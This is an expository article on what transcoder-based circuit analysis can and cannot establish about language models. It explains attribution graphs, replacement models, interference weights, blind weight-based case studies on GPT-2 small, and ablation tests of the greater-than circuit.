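# What transcoder-based circuit analysis can and cannot establish about a language model

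## What a transcoder is and how a circuit is read from it

A transcoder is a separate neural network trained to imitate an MLP layer of a language model in a form that is easier to inspect. Researchers use it in mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain in human terms what a neural network computes. Such an explanation is often a circuit, a graph whose nodes are parts of the model and whose edges represent how much one part contributes to another. The graph should be small enough to read and complete enough to account for some behaviour, such as closing a bracket or naming the sport an athlete plays.

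*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed how to trace circuits through transcoders, both with case studies on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied a variant of the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. In all three papers, the circuit runs through the transcoder's parts rather than the model's own, so what it establishes about the model depends on how well, and in which respects, the transcoder's parts substitute for the model's.

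### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each token. This vector is the residual stream. In GPT-2 small it has 768 entries. Every layer of the model contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP layer, and each of these adds its output to the residual stream without erasing what was there:

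    x_mid  = x_pre + (sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads)
    x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier components, and nearly everything below depends on this.

Attention heads move information between tokens, and each head has two parts. The QK circuit compares the residual stream at the current token with the residual stream at each token up to that point and, through a function called the softmax, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The OV circuit is a fixed matrix, W_OV, that determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. If A(t,s) is the weight that the head at token t gives to token s, the head's output at t is

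    Σ_s A(t,s) · W_OV x_s

Once the attention pattern is known, this output is linear in the residual stream.

The MLP layer transforms each token's state separately. It multiplies the state vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The units in the middle are its neurons. They often make poor nodes for a circuit because they are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron fires in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several of them.

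### Where circuits through sparse autoencoders stall

The standard remedy for polysemantic neurons is the sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions, called features, are often much easier to interpret than neurons. A researcher can train one autoencoder on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, but tracing how the input features produce an output feature still requires going through the layer's neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues note that an autoencoder feature is typically a dense combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so there are too many neurons to account for.

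On a single prompt, one can measure the early feature's overall effect on the later one without analyzing individual neurons, either by changing the early feature and observing the later one or by computing a gradient. But the result depends on the prompt. For example, if a neuron computes max(0, z − 1), where z is the activation of the early feature, a slight increase in z has no effect on the neuron's output at z = 0.5 but raises it by the same amount at z = 2. An MLP layer combines the outputs of thousands of such nonlinear neurons.

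Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that matters for some later feature on one input. That measurement does not show whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish feature fires on other inputs where the later one does not. Averaging over many inputs does not solve this, because the average does not show how important the connection was on any one of them.

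### Encoder, decoder and loss

A transcoder has the same design as the autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP layer's output from the layer's input.

    z(x)  = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
    TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each entry z_i of z(x) is the activation of one feature. Row i of W_enc is that feature's encoder vector, e_i, whose dot product with x (plus a bias) determines whether the feature fires and how strongly. Column i of W_dec is its decoder vector, d_i, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Dunefsky and colleagues gave their transcoders 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions (24,576 features for GPT-2 small) and trained them on 60 million tokens of web text. Some later transcoders use a different activation function, such as one that keeps only the k largest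 values, but the reasoning below stays the same.

The training loss has two terms:

    L(x) = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ ‖z(x)‖₁

The squared error pushes the transcoder's output towards the MLP layer's output. The sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the activations, pushes most of them to zero, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy the training trades for sparsity. Researchers usually measure this trade-off by L0, the average number of features active on a token, and by the increase in the language model's prediction loss when the transcoder replaces the MLP layer. On these measures, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did as well as sparse autoencoders or better in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. However, they tuned the learning rate using only transcoders, which may have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage.

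Like the MLP layer it replaces, a transcoder contains a nonlinearity. Ge and colleagues argue that the replacement is still useful because the transcoder's nonlinearity acts on features, which are sparse and mostly interpretable, whereas the MLP layer's acts on neurons that don't correspond to anything in particular. In the resulting graph, the nonlinearities are at the nodes, and the connections between nodes involve only addition and matrix multiplication.

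This loss compares two outputs at the same input, but not how those outputs change when the input changes, so a transcoder can score well while computing its output differently from the original model. The training inputs come from ordinary text, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with zero error on its training distribution could have learned a different function and be wrong on other inputs. Per-layer transcoders are also scored one layer at a time during training, on inputs from the intact model rather than inputs that other transcoders have already distorted.

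The penalty in the loss makes features fire rarely, in the hope that such features will be monosemantic, but the loss does not measure meaning directly. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on a model with 410 million parameters. A rater examined 50 random transcoder features mixed with 50 from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which were which. The rater found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features, a possible pattern in 8 and none in 1. For the autoencoder features, the counts were 38, 8 and 4. This is encouraging, but the rater saw only the examples on which each feature fired most strongly, and Ameisen and colleagues report that weak activations are often polysemantic.

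### The edge between two features

Let feature i belong to the transcoder of an early layer and feature j to that of a later one, and consider both at the same token. As long as j is active, its ReLU does nothing, and its activation is the dot product e_j · x_mid plus a constant. Because x_mid is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, the dot product splits into one term for each of them. The early MLP layer's share is e_j · MLP(x). Replacing the MLP layer by its transcoder turns this share into a sum over features:

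    e_j · MLP(x) ≈ e_j · TC(x) = Σ_i z_i (d_i · e_j) + constant

The contribution of feature i to feature j is therefore

    z_i × (d_i · e_j)

Suppose feature i has an activation of 2.0, and the dot product of its decoder vector with feature j's encoder vector is 0.4. Then i contributes 0.8 to the input of j. On another prompt, where i has an activation of 5.0, it contributes 2.0. The 0.4 is the same on every prompt because it depends only on the weights of the two transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues call the dot product the input-invariant part of the edge and the activation the input-dependent part. Being able to separate the two was their main reason for using transcoders.

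Feature j fires only if its total input is positive. If everything else that feeds into it, including the bias, comes to −0.3, the 0.8 from i gives it an activation of 0.5. If everything else comes to −1.5, j stays at zero and the contribution from i has no effect. Ge and colleagues write that when i fires again on a new input, one can largely expect j to fire too, unless features with negative edges to j are also active.

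This calculation involves two approximations. The first, marked by the ≈ sign, is the transcoder's error. The second concerns layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before every attention or MLP layer by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Dunefsky and colleagues measure this factor on the prompt and treat it as a constant. The 0.4 is therefore the same on every prompt only up to a scale factor, which varies between prompts.

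### The edge through an attention head

The formula so far covers features at the same token. A feature at an earlier token s can reach feature j at token t only through attention heads. For a head that lies between the two, Dunefsky and colleagues write the contribution of token s to feature j as

    A(t,s) × ((W_OVᵀ e_j) · x_s)

and since the residual stream x_s is again a sum, one can pick out the part that feature i wrote there:

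    A(t,s) × z_i × (e_jᵀ W_OV d_i)

If the head at t gives token s a weight of 0.5, feature i has an activation of 2.0 and the last bracket equals 0.4, the contribution is 0.5 × 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.4. The vector W_OVᵀ e_j works like a new encoder vector placed before the head, so one can keep tracing backwards from it with the same arithmetic.

This edge is linear only because A(t,s) is treated as fixed. In the actual model, feature i might also have affected where the head attends. Ge and colleagues show that the score behind each attention weight is a sum of terms for pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens. These pairwise terms do not fit into a graph whose edges each connect one feature to one other. Like most work since, Dunefsky and colleagues leave out the QK circuit, so their circuits show what a head copied but not why it attended there.

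### The local replacement model

A single edge involves two transcoders, but to trace a whole computation, from the prompt to the predicted word, researchers replace all the MLP layers with transcoders at once. The resulting "replacement model" is a rough copy on its own, because each transcoder receives inputs that earlier ones have distorted, and the errors build up. Ameisen and colleagues trained replacements for an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. The largest, with 10 million features, gave the same most likely next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. That figure excludes easy cases, because they tested only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.

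To study one prompt they correct the copy until it fits. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the procedure for per-layer transcoders, and it comes down to four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer, the attention patterns, and the denominators of the layer normalisations.
2. Put the transcoder in the place of each MLP layer.
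3. At each layer and token, add the difference between what the MLP layer produced and what the transcoder produced, as a constant vector.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their recorded values.

This is the local replacement model. Its only nonlinearities are the features' activation functions, and each feature's input is an exact sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Ameisen and colleagues call the graph of these contributions an attribution graph. Its nodes are the features active on the prompt, the token embeddings, the candidate next tokens at the output, and the corrections from step 3, which are called error nodes.

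An edge in this graph sums all the linear paths from one node to another, both directly through the residual stream and through any sequence of attention heads. Hanna and Ameisen compute all the edges into a node at once by feeding the node's encoder vector into a backward pass through the frozen model. They trace back from up to 7,500 features per prompt. For display, they keep the nodes that carry 80 percent of the influence on the output and the edges that carry 98 percent.

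An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one ends there unexplained. Sometimes this matters little. But Ameisen and colleagues also show a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the features behind the refusal had come from. The graph also omits every feature that did not fire, even if its inactivity helps explain the output. For example, they describe a circuit in which features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. To see this suppression in a graph, one has to suspect it beforehand and add the inactive features by hand.

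The local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's output on the prompt it was built for, but this match doesn't support the circuit, because Step 3 guarantees it for any transcoder. Suppose one entry of an MLP layer's output is 1.0 and the transcoder predicts 0.7. The error node supplies the remaining 0.3, so the sum is 1.0. If the transcoder had never been trained and always predicted zero, the error node would supply 1.0 and the sum would still be 1.0.

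Smaller error nodes mean that the features reproduce more of the model's activations, but even small errors do not show that the features compute them in the same way as the model. The functions x² and x both equal 1 at x = 1, but at x = 1.1 they equal 1.21 and 1.1. Similarly, a replacement model can match the original on a prompt and still respond differently to a change, so both have to be tested with the same change. Ameisen and colleagues call the degree to which the responses match mechanistic faithfulness. When they perturbed a local replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

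### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

The transcoders described so far are per-layer transcoders: each reads the input of one MLP layer and predicts the output of the same layer. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder for most of their work. Its features also read at one layer, but each has a separate decoder for that layer and for every later one, and the prediction for MLP layer ℓ adds up what the features of all layers k up to ℓ write there:

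    ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) z_k

Many models repeat the same information in successive layers, and one cross-layer feature can replace the repeated features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features. In the cross-layer graph, the Copenhagen features were all in layer 1. For one analogy prompt of this sort, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones.

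Cross-layer graphs also attribute less of the influence on the output to error nodes. On another prompt, 61 percent of that influence could be traced to the prompt's tokens in the cross-layer graph, compared with 37 percent in the per-layer graph. The two were nearly equal (0.80 and 0.78) on a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete explanations. Cross-layer transcoders have many more decoder weights than per-layer ones, by a factor of roughly half the number of layers in the model.

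The shorter cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it may be wrong in a way the longer per-layer graph is not. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph does not show this. Ameisen and colleagues concede that if the original model does work this way, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful here. A per-layer transcoder has to perform its computation at the same layer as the MLP it replaces, but that alone does not make it faithful. In the perturbation tests, the two kinds of transcoder were about equally accurate on the direction of the effects.

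### Three claims from one circuit

The 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65 percent confidence. Ameisen and colleagues drew an attribution graph for this prompt. One path in the graph leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general, and another leads from "Michael Jordan" to features for basketball. A researcher could use this graph to make claims about the replacement model, about the original model on this prompt, or about the original model in general. Each kind of claim needs different evidence.

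That the Michael Jordan features add a certain amount to the input of the basketball features is a claim about the replacement model, strictly the local one for this prompt. It follows from the weights, the recorded activations and the frozen attention patterns. If the arithmetic is right, the claim is true, and no experiment on the original model could overturn it. (The label "Michael Jordan" is another matter, since a person chose it after looking at examples.)

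We can test whether the original model reached "basketball" on this prompt through these two paths only by intervening in that model. Researchers usually change a feature's activation from z to z′, add the decoder vector times z′ − z to the output of the real MLP layer, and let the rest of the model run. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either the sport features or the Michael Jordan features, the output changed a good deal and the other group changed comparatively little, as expected from parallel paths. Over 20 prompts, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

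Some of this agreement is guaranteed, however. With attention patterns frozen, suppressing feature A must change the input of feature B by about the amount on the edge, because the experiment repeats the dot product that gave the edge its value. The informative test is whether the change then travels from B to C and on to the output as the graph predicts. The researchers who designed these experiments also described them as coarse. To shift the output, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values, although setting them to zero should have been enough, and they usually reported the range of layers in which the intervention had the largest effect.

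The broadest claim would be that the model names athletes' sports in this way in general. Dunefsky and colleagues present input-invariant weights as information about the model's general behaviour, but these weights belong to the replacement, and many may have no effect, whatever the input. With millions of features writing to the same residual stream, two features can have a large dot product by accident and never be active together, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, they found that a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, connected features that were never active at the same time.

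Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features fire together removes much of the interference. But the ranking of the connections then depends heavily on those statistics and less on the weights, which were supposed to make the claim general. Edges through attention heads are even harder to generalise because they change with the attention pattern, so Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as valid only locally. A feature's role on one prompt may also be a poor guide to its role on others. For example, one of the features they grouped under Michael Jordan's name fires more strongly on the word "synergy".

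## Reading a citation feature of GPT-2 small from its weights

If a transcoder's weights carry general information about a model, a researcher should be able to work out what a feature responds to without seeing any text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on randomly chosen features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small (counting from 0) and called it a blind case study. Researchers often read the texts that activate a feature before tracing its circuit. With a label already in mind, they may look for paths that support it and ignore those that don't fit, even if those paths show that the tracing method is faulty.

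In a blind case study, the researchers could not look at the tokens of any prompt and referred to prompts and tokens only by number. They could still run the model on a hidden prompt, record the resulting activations and circuits, and use anything they could derive from the weights alone.

### From weights to words

To connect weights with words, Dunefsky and colleagues used what they call de-embeddings. If E_v is the initial embedding of token v, the dot product

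    e_j · E_v

is the amount that token v adds directly to the input of feature j. The de-embedding of feature j is the list of these scores for all of the model's 50,000 or so tokens. For one layer-0 feature, the highest scores belonged to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These are endings of European surnames, many of them Polish, so the feature probably fires on such names.

Layer-0 features tend to respond to single tokens, which makes their de-embeddings easy to read. In later layers the token's own embedding is only one of many inputs, so the researchers found the layer-0 features with the largest dot products d_i · e_j with the later feature and read their de-embeddings instead.

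This dot product is the input-invariant part of an edge. Saying that the connection holds for all inputs means only that feature i pushes the input of feature j in the same direction whenever i fires. Feature j may still not fire, and i may never fire on a text where j could.

### The semicolon in prompt 5701

Feature 355's activation exceeded 11 on only 11 of the first 12,800 prompts in the training data. The researchers picked one of these, prompt 5701, where the activation was 11.91 on token 37, and traced the feature's strongest inputs.

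Two of these came from layer-0 features at token 37, and the top de-embeddings of both were variants of the semicolon. A layer-6 feature at the same token also contributed, and its largest weights from layer 0 were from those same two features. The other inputs came from earlier tokens through attention heads. Token 36 had a feature for years such as 1973 and 1966, and token 31 had one for opening brackets. Token 35 had a layer-6 feature with large weights from two layer-0 features, one for Eastern European surname endings and one for English surnames such as Burnett and Hawkins.

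An opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon suggested a citation like "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". On a second hidden prompt, the researchers filtered out the semicolon feature they already knew and again found an opening bracket and a year, although the year came through a different attention head. Earlier in that prompt, they found a feature whose top tokens included "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". They settled on the hypothesis that the feature they were studying responds to semicolons in academic citations, and then looked at the text.

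Prompt 5701 contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The other top examples also fitted the hypothesis, and the researchers found no unrelated ones among them.

However, they were probably wrong to conclude that token 35 was part of a surname. If the bracket is token 31 and the year is token 36, "Poeck" most likely takes up tokens 32 to 34, and token 35 is the comma. The circuit had also shown layer-0 features for "P" at token 32 and "ck" at token 34. The layer-6 feature would then have fired on the comma after the name, and its information about the name must have come through attention heads. The weights used to label the feature connect features at the same token, so they probably did not make it fire here.

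The researchers noticed that many of the top examples had a comma before the year, but their circuits contained no comma feature. They therefore compared "(Leisman, 1976;" with "(Leisman 1976;". In the original model, feature 355 fired at 12.48 with the comma and 12.13 without it. When they replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the values were 4.86 and 4.91. The comma made little difference in either case, but with the transcoders the feature fired at only about 40 percent of its original strength.

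### Nine features, two of them missed

The features for "P" and "ck" also show that much of the hidden prompt could still be inferred under the rules. Layer-0 features often stand for single tokens, so a list of the active ones nearly reveals the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore ran restricted blind case studies, in which they could not use the activations of layer-0 features either. They could still see which layer-0 features had large weights to a later feature, but not whether those features were active on the prompt.

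The paper's main text gives the number of case studies as nine in one place and eight in another. The full list in the appendix has nine, seven of which were restricted. The researchers judged the outcomes themselves.

| Feature | Rules | Guess | Pattern in the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | ordinary | semicolons in academic citations | as guessed | success |
| 1447 | restricted | the single token "All" | as guessed | success |
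| 6569 | restricted | "told" or "said" in an interview | as guessed | success |
| 4911 | restricted | "though" or "although" at the start of a clause | as guessed | success |
| 6414 | restricted | largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | as guessed | success |
| 235 | ordinary | past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | forms of "caught" | mostly a success |
| 2725 | restricted | not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal language | not offering or providing things in general | mostly a success |
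| 479 | restricted | phrases like "with a total estimated" | a feature of the local context | failure |
| 9030 | restricted | "biology" as a subject of study | scientific subjects, including chemistry and economics | failure |

Five successes in nine attempts is a good result, since a random guess about unseen text would almost never be right. But nine features are a tiny sample of those in the transcoder. One of the successes, for feature 6414, was a correct prediction that the feature would make little sense. The feature may be polysemantic, and neither the texts nor the circuit showed a clear meaning for it.

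The guess for feature 9030 was too narrow. Feature 235 received its main input from a layer-7 feature with large weights from layer-0 features for "caught", "captured" and "catch". The researchers expected feature 235 to fire on synonyms of "caught" too, but its top examples contained only forms of "caught", so this guess was too broad.

In all of these examples "caught" was also a participle, as in "He was caught". In the original model, the feature fired at 19.97 on that sentence and at 0.81 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in place of the earlier MLP layers, the values were 16.45 and 9.00. The transcoders only partly reproduce the original model's almost complete separation of the two uses, so someone could read their weights perfectly and still underestimate that separation.

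Feature 479 is the most instructive failure. Most of its input came from earlier tokens through attention heads, and the de-embeddings along those paths mixed words such as "estimated", "total", "airport" and "crowds". After three prompts, the researchers guessed that it fired on phrases like "with a total estimated". Several of the strongest examples did contain such phrases, but many of the weaker ones looked different.

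The same could be true of the features they guessed correctly. They formed their hypothesis about feature 355 from prompts that activated it strongly, and checked that hypothesis against the feature's top-activating prompts. The label "semicolons in citations" may accurately describe those prompts but not the texts on which the feature has an activation of 2 or 3.

### Large weights that never matter

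In the ordinary case studies, the researchers used the activations on a hidden prompt to decide which connections to follow. When they work from weights alone, they don't have those activations, and they also have to deal with interference between unrelated features.

Some accidental overlap between feature vectors is unavoidable with 24,576 features in 768 dimensions. Two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 in absolute value, and the largest among 24,576 such pairs would be about 0.15. Small overlaps also add up. If 50 unrelated features are active, each with an activation of 1, their contributions to a later feature partly cancel, but the remainder is typically around 0.036 × √50 ≈ 0.25, which is more than the largest single overlap would contribute. The vectors of a trained transcoder aren't random, so the real figures will differ,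 but the problem does not depend on the exact values.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example from their 18-layer model. One feature of its cross-layer transcoder promotes the names of games. When they listed its largest weights, many of the connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. They then corrected each weight V_ij with firing statistics from a large sample of text:

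    E[a_j a_i] / E[a_j] × V_ij

Here a_i and a_j are the activations of the earlier and the later feature, and E is the average over the sample. If the two are never active together, the product is zero, however large the weight. In the new ranking, many more of the game feature's connections made sense. Another game-name feature and a feature for ultimate frisbee, which also had large raw weights, stayed near the top.

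However, this correction hides inhibition. If feature i reliably stops feature j from firing, the two are almost never active together, so the formula gives their connection a value near zero even though it matters every time i fires.

The other remedy is to study fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 had positive weights to features for sums that end in 5. Arithmetic also lets researchers test a label on every possible input, which exposed several mistakes. Using text examples alone, they had labeled a "6 + 9" feature as one for sums ending in 5. This check isn't possible for ordinary language, which has no complete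 set of inputs.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference was the main reason for studying graphs of single prompts. The evidence that interference weights can be useless or harmful in a trained language model comes from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a later study of a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers fitted a transcoder to its MLP layer and wrote out the about 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They then estimated how much each weight affected the model's predictions.

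The largest weight from the token "IN" to any output was to "utions", as if the two formed a word. In the training data "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make the predictions worse. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70 percent of weights with the least effect on the output raised the prediction loss by only 0.01 nats. Most of the weights can therefore be removed with little effect on the loss, but their size is a poor guide to which ones.

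Another feature in the same model fires strongly on line breaks and weakly on certain other whitespace tokens. In its de-embedding, which lists its weights from tokens, the line break has only a small positive weight, and those other whitespace tokens have the most negative weights. Anyone reading this list would conclude that the feature does not fire on whitespace. The largest positive weights come from token positions, but these are also misleading because the position information that arrives through attention roughly cancels them. Other features are easier to interpret. For one that fires on Chinese text, the largest weights to the outputs are helpful and easy to understand. But the weights alone do not show whether they are misleading for a given feature.

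### Automating the blind reading

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, turned the procedure into an automatic method called WeightLens. It describes a feature by the tokens that activate it and works through the model from the first layer to the last:

1. Compute the feature's de-embedding and keep only the outliers. In GPT-2 small, the threshold is 4 standard deviations from the mean.
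2. Find the earlier features with unusually large weights to this one (at least 3 standard deviations) and add the tokens from their descriptions to the list of candidates.
3. Run the model on the candidates and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

The first two steps cannot rule out interference, because an accidental weight can also be an outlier, as "utions" was. Ruling it out takes the third step, which requires running the model, so the final description is no longer based on weights alone.

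WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8 percent of the features in Dunefsky and colleagues' GPT-2 small transcoders, compared with 32.7 percent for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 percent for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. These percentages measure how many features respond to particular tokens regardless of context. Feature 355 depends on the citation around its semicolon, so WeightLens could at best describe it as a semicolon feature, and only if a semicolon alone activates it.

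Golimblevskaia and colleagues also had a language model grade the descriptions of features in Gemma 2 2B. Texts written to match a WeightLens description activated the feature at least as reliably as texts written to match a description based on its strongest activations. WeightLens did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature stays inactive on texts that don't fit the description. Many features evidently also fired in contexts that WeightLens had not identified from the weights. But where WeightLens found no valid description, the activation-based descriptions were also poor, so some of the difficulty lies in the features themselves.

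For features that depend on context, the same researchers used prompts again. They sampled 100 activations of each feature from across its full range, including weak ones, and traced which earlier tokens had contributed to each activation through attention heads. They report that this sampling represents a feature's general behaviour more faithfully than the strongest examples do.

Weights are easier to compare with activations in a board game, because every input is a position that one can look up. An independent researcher used only the weights to trace features through a three-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves in six-by-six Othello. The researcher started from the output for square A1, followed the largest dot products backwards and arrived at the sensible rule that A1 is legal if it is empty, A2 holds an opponent's piece and A3 holds one's own.

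The last feature on this path fired on boards where A1 was legal, except before the final move, even though its strongly negative weight to the A1 output suggests that it fires when A1 is illegal. The researcher guessed that it evens out the predictions in the middle of the game, when many moves are legal. Even for the sensible rule, the researcher used the weights only to pick out the path, and interpreted each feature on it by averaging the boards on which it fired. The researcher did not intervene in the model to test whether it follows the rule.

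## Testing the greater-than circuit of GPT-2 small by ablation

A circuit read from weights, or traced on a few prompts, is a hypothesis. Researchers often test such hypotheses by ablation, switching off parts of a network and measuring how its output changes. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for a behaviour of GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had traced through the model's own neurons. Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model should continue with a two-digit number greater than 37, because a war cannot end before it starts.

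The earlier researchers found that MLP 10, the MLP layer in the second-to-last layer, plays an important part in this. They scored the model by its probability difference. If YY stands for the last two digits of the starting year and p(y) for the probability of the continuation y, this is

    Σ_{y > YY} p(y) − Σ_{y ≤ YY} p(y)

If the model puts 70 percent on later years, 10 percent on the starting year and earlier ones, and 20 percent on other tokens, the score is 0.6. A model that spread its probability evenly over all years would score about zero on average across all starting years.

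### Features for ranges of years

Dunefsky and colleagues began with a single prompt and traced the largest contributions backwards. The paths led to features in the transcoder for MLP 10, and from there through head 1 of layer 9 to features in earlier layers. This result agreed with the earlier account of MLP 10, which used a different method.

They then generated a prompt for each of the 100 years from 1700 to 1799 and looked for the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most. Variance is a sensible first filter because a feature that fires equally strongly for 1712 and 1788 cannot help the model tell them apart. For the features that passed this filter, the strongest inputs through head 1 of layer 9 came from layer-0 features with two-digit numbers at the top of their de-embeddings. Two-digit numbers also appeared when the researchers ranked the connections by weight alone, without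 any prompt. Only 100 of the model's 50,000 or so tokens are two-digit numbers, so interference is unlikely to explain this result.

The researchers calculated each feature's direct effect on the score of every year token by multiplying the feature's activation by the dot product of its decoder vector with the token's output vector. The three features with the highest variance each respond most strongly to a certain range of years. Each one raises the scores of years after its range and lowers the scores of years before it.

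### Keeping only the top features

Dunefsky and colleagues took the 100 features with the highest variance, kept the top k and set all the others in the transcoder to zero. They measured the mean probability difference for every k from 1 to 100, then did the same with the neurons of MLP 10. For comparison, they ran the original model and a version in which the complete transcoder replaced MLP 10.

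With fewer than 24 features, the transcoder did better than the same number of neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original model's score. Adding the 24th feature lowered the score sharply. That feature, number 5315, raises all years by about the same amount, which the researchers suggest might explain the drop. The complete transcoder also scored below the original model.

An equal boost for all years can't fully explain the harm, though. Doubling the weight of every year in the example above, before the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to one, changes the proportions from 70 : 10 : 20 to 140 : 20 : 20 and raises the probability difference from 0.6 to about 0.67. The harm probably comes from something the direct effect leaves out. Feature 5315 also changes the input of layer 11. If it writes a large vector, it increases the denominator of the final layer normalisation,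 which shrinks the differences between years that the other features have created.

The researchers also plotted the curve without feature 5315. This second curve is weaker evidence than the first because they removed the feature after seeing that it lowered the scores, whereas they had ranked the features by variance before they knew the scores.

The comparison with neurons also favours the transcoder, because the ablation sets units to zero. The transcoder is trained to keep most features at zero on any given token, so zeroing them often changes nothing. Most of the layer's 3,072 neurons are active to some degree on every token, and zeroing thousands of them removes much that is unrelated to years. Holding each ablated neuron at its average over the prompts would have preserved the part of its activation that stays constant across prompts. The result still shows that the transcoder gives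 a much shorter description of the task than the neurons do under this kind of ablation.

### From the transcoder back to MLP 10

Replacing MLP 10 with the complete transcoder lowers the score, and keeping only a few of the transcoder's features changes it again. The ablation curve shows how much of the task those features can do within the transcoder. It is evidence about the components of MLP 10 only if the transcoder divides up the computation the way MLP 10 does.

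Suppose someone trained a second transcoder whose features responded to single years instead of ranges, and it reproduced the output of MLP 10 equally well. Ablating those features would show that this transcoder depends on them. Both transcoders' ablation results would be correct, but neither would show whether MLP 10 itself uses ranges, single years or neither. Dunefsky and colleagues conclude only that their transcoder's features suggest a simple way in which MLP 10 may approximately work.

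Changing the input of MLP 10 would be more informative than leaving the MLP in place and subtracting a feature's contribution from its output. Only one layer follows MLP 10, so most of the change caused by the subtraction would come directly from the decoder vector, whether or not MLP 10 uses such a feature. To change the input, one could, for example, replace the output of head 1 of layer 9 with its output for a different starting year, then compare how the MLP layer and the transcoder respond.

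The ablation also covers only MLP 10, the end of the circuit, so the curve doesn't test the path from the layer-0 features through head 1 of layer 9. All the prompts use the same sentence, with years from the same century. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, mentions that researchers have since replicated the greater-than mechanism with them. A replication makes it less likely that the result was an accident of one training run, but transcoders with similar training objectives may share the same errors.

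### Measures of output fidelity

Researchers usually judge a replacement by its output fidelity, or how closely it reproduces the original's outputs. A replacement can do well on one measure of fidelity and poorly on another.

The mildest test replaces only one MLP layer with its transcoder. Dunefsky and colleagues did this on 3.2 million tokens of web text and recorded how much the prediction loss rose. They also recorded the loss when the layer always produced its average output, because the rise is hard to interpret without that baseline. If the constant output raises the loss by only 0.05, a transcoder that raises it by 0.02 has lost 40 percent of what the layer contributes. The average loss can also hide the complete failure of a rare behaviour. If only one token in 100,000 needs the greater-than circuit, and the loss on that token rises by 5, the average loss rises by 0.00005.

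A harder test replaces all the MLP layers at once and counts how often the most likely next token stays the same. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported 50 percent agreement on this test for Anthropic's 18-layer model. They had filtered out the easy prompts, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a figure of about 50 percent for "prompts from the Pile", a large public collection of text, but doesn't mention the filter, so readers could easily mistake this for a figure for ordinary text.

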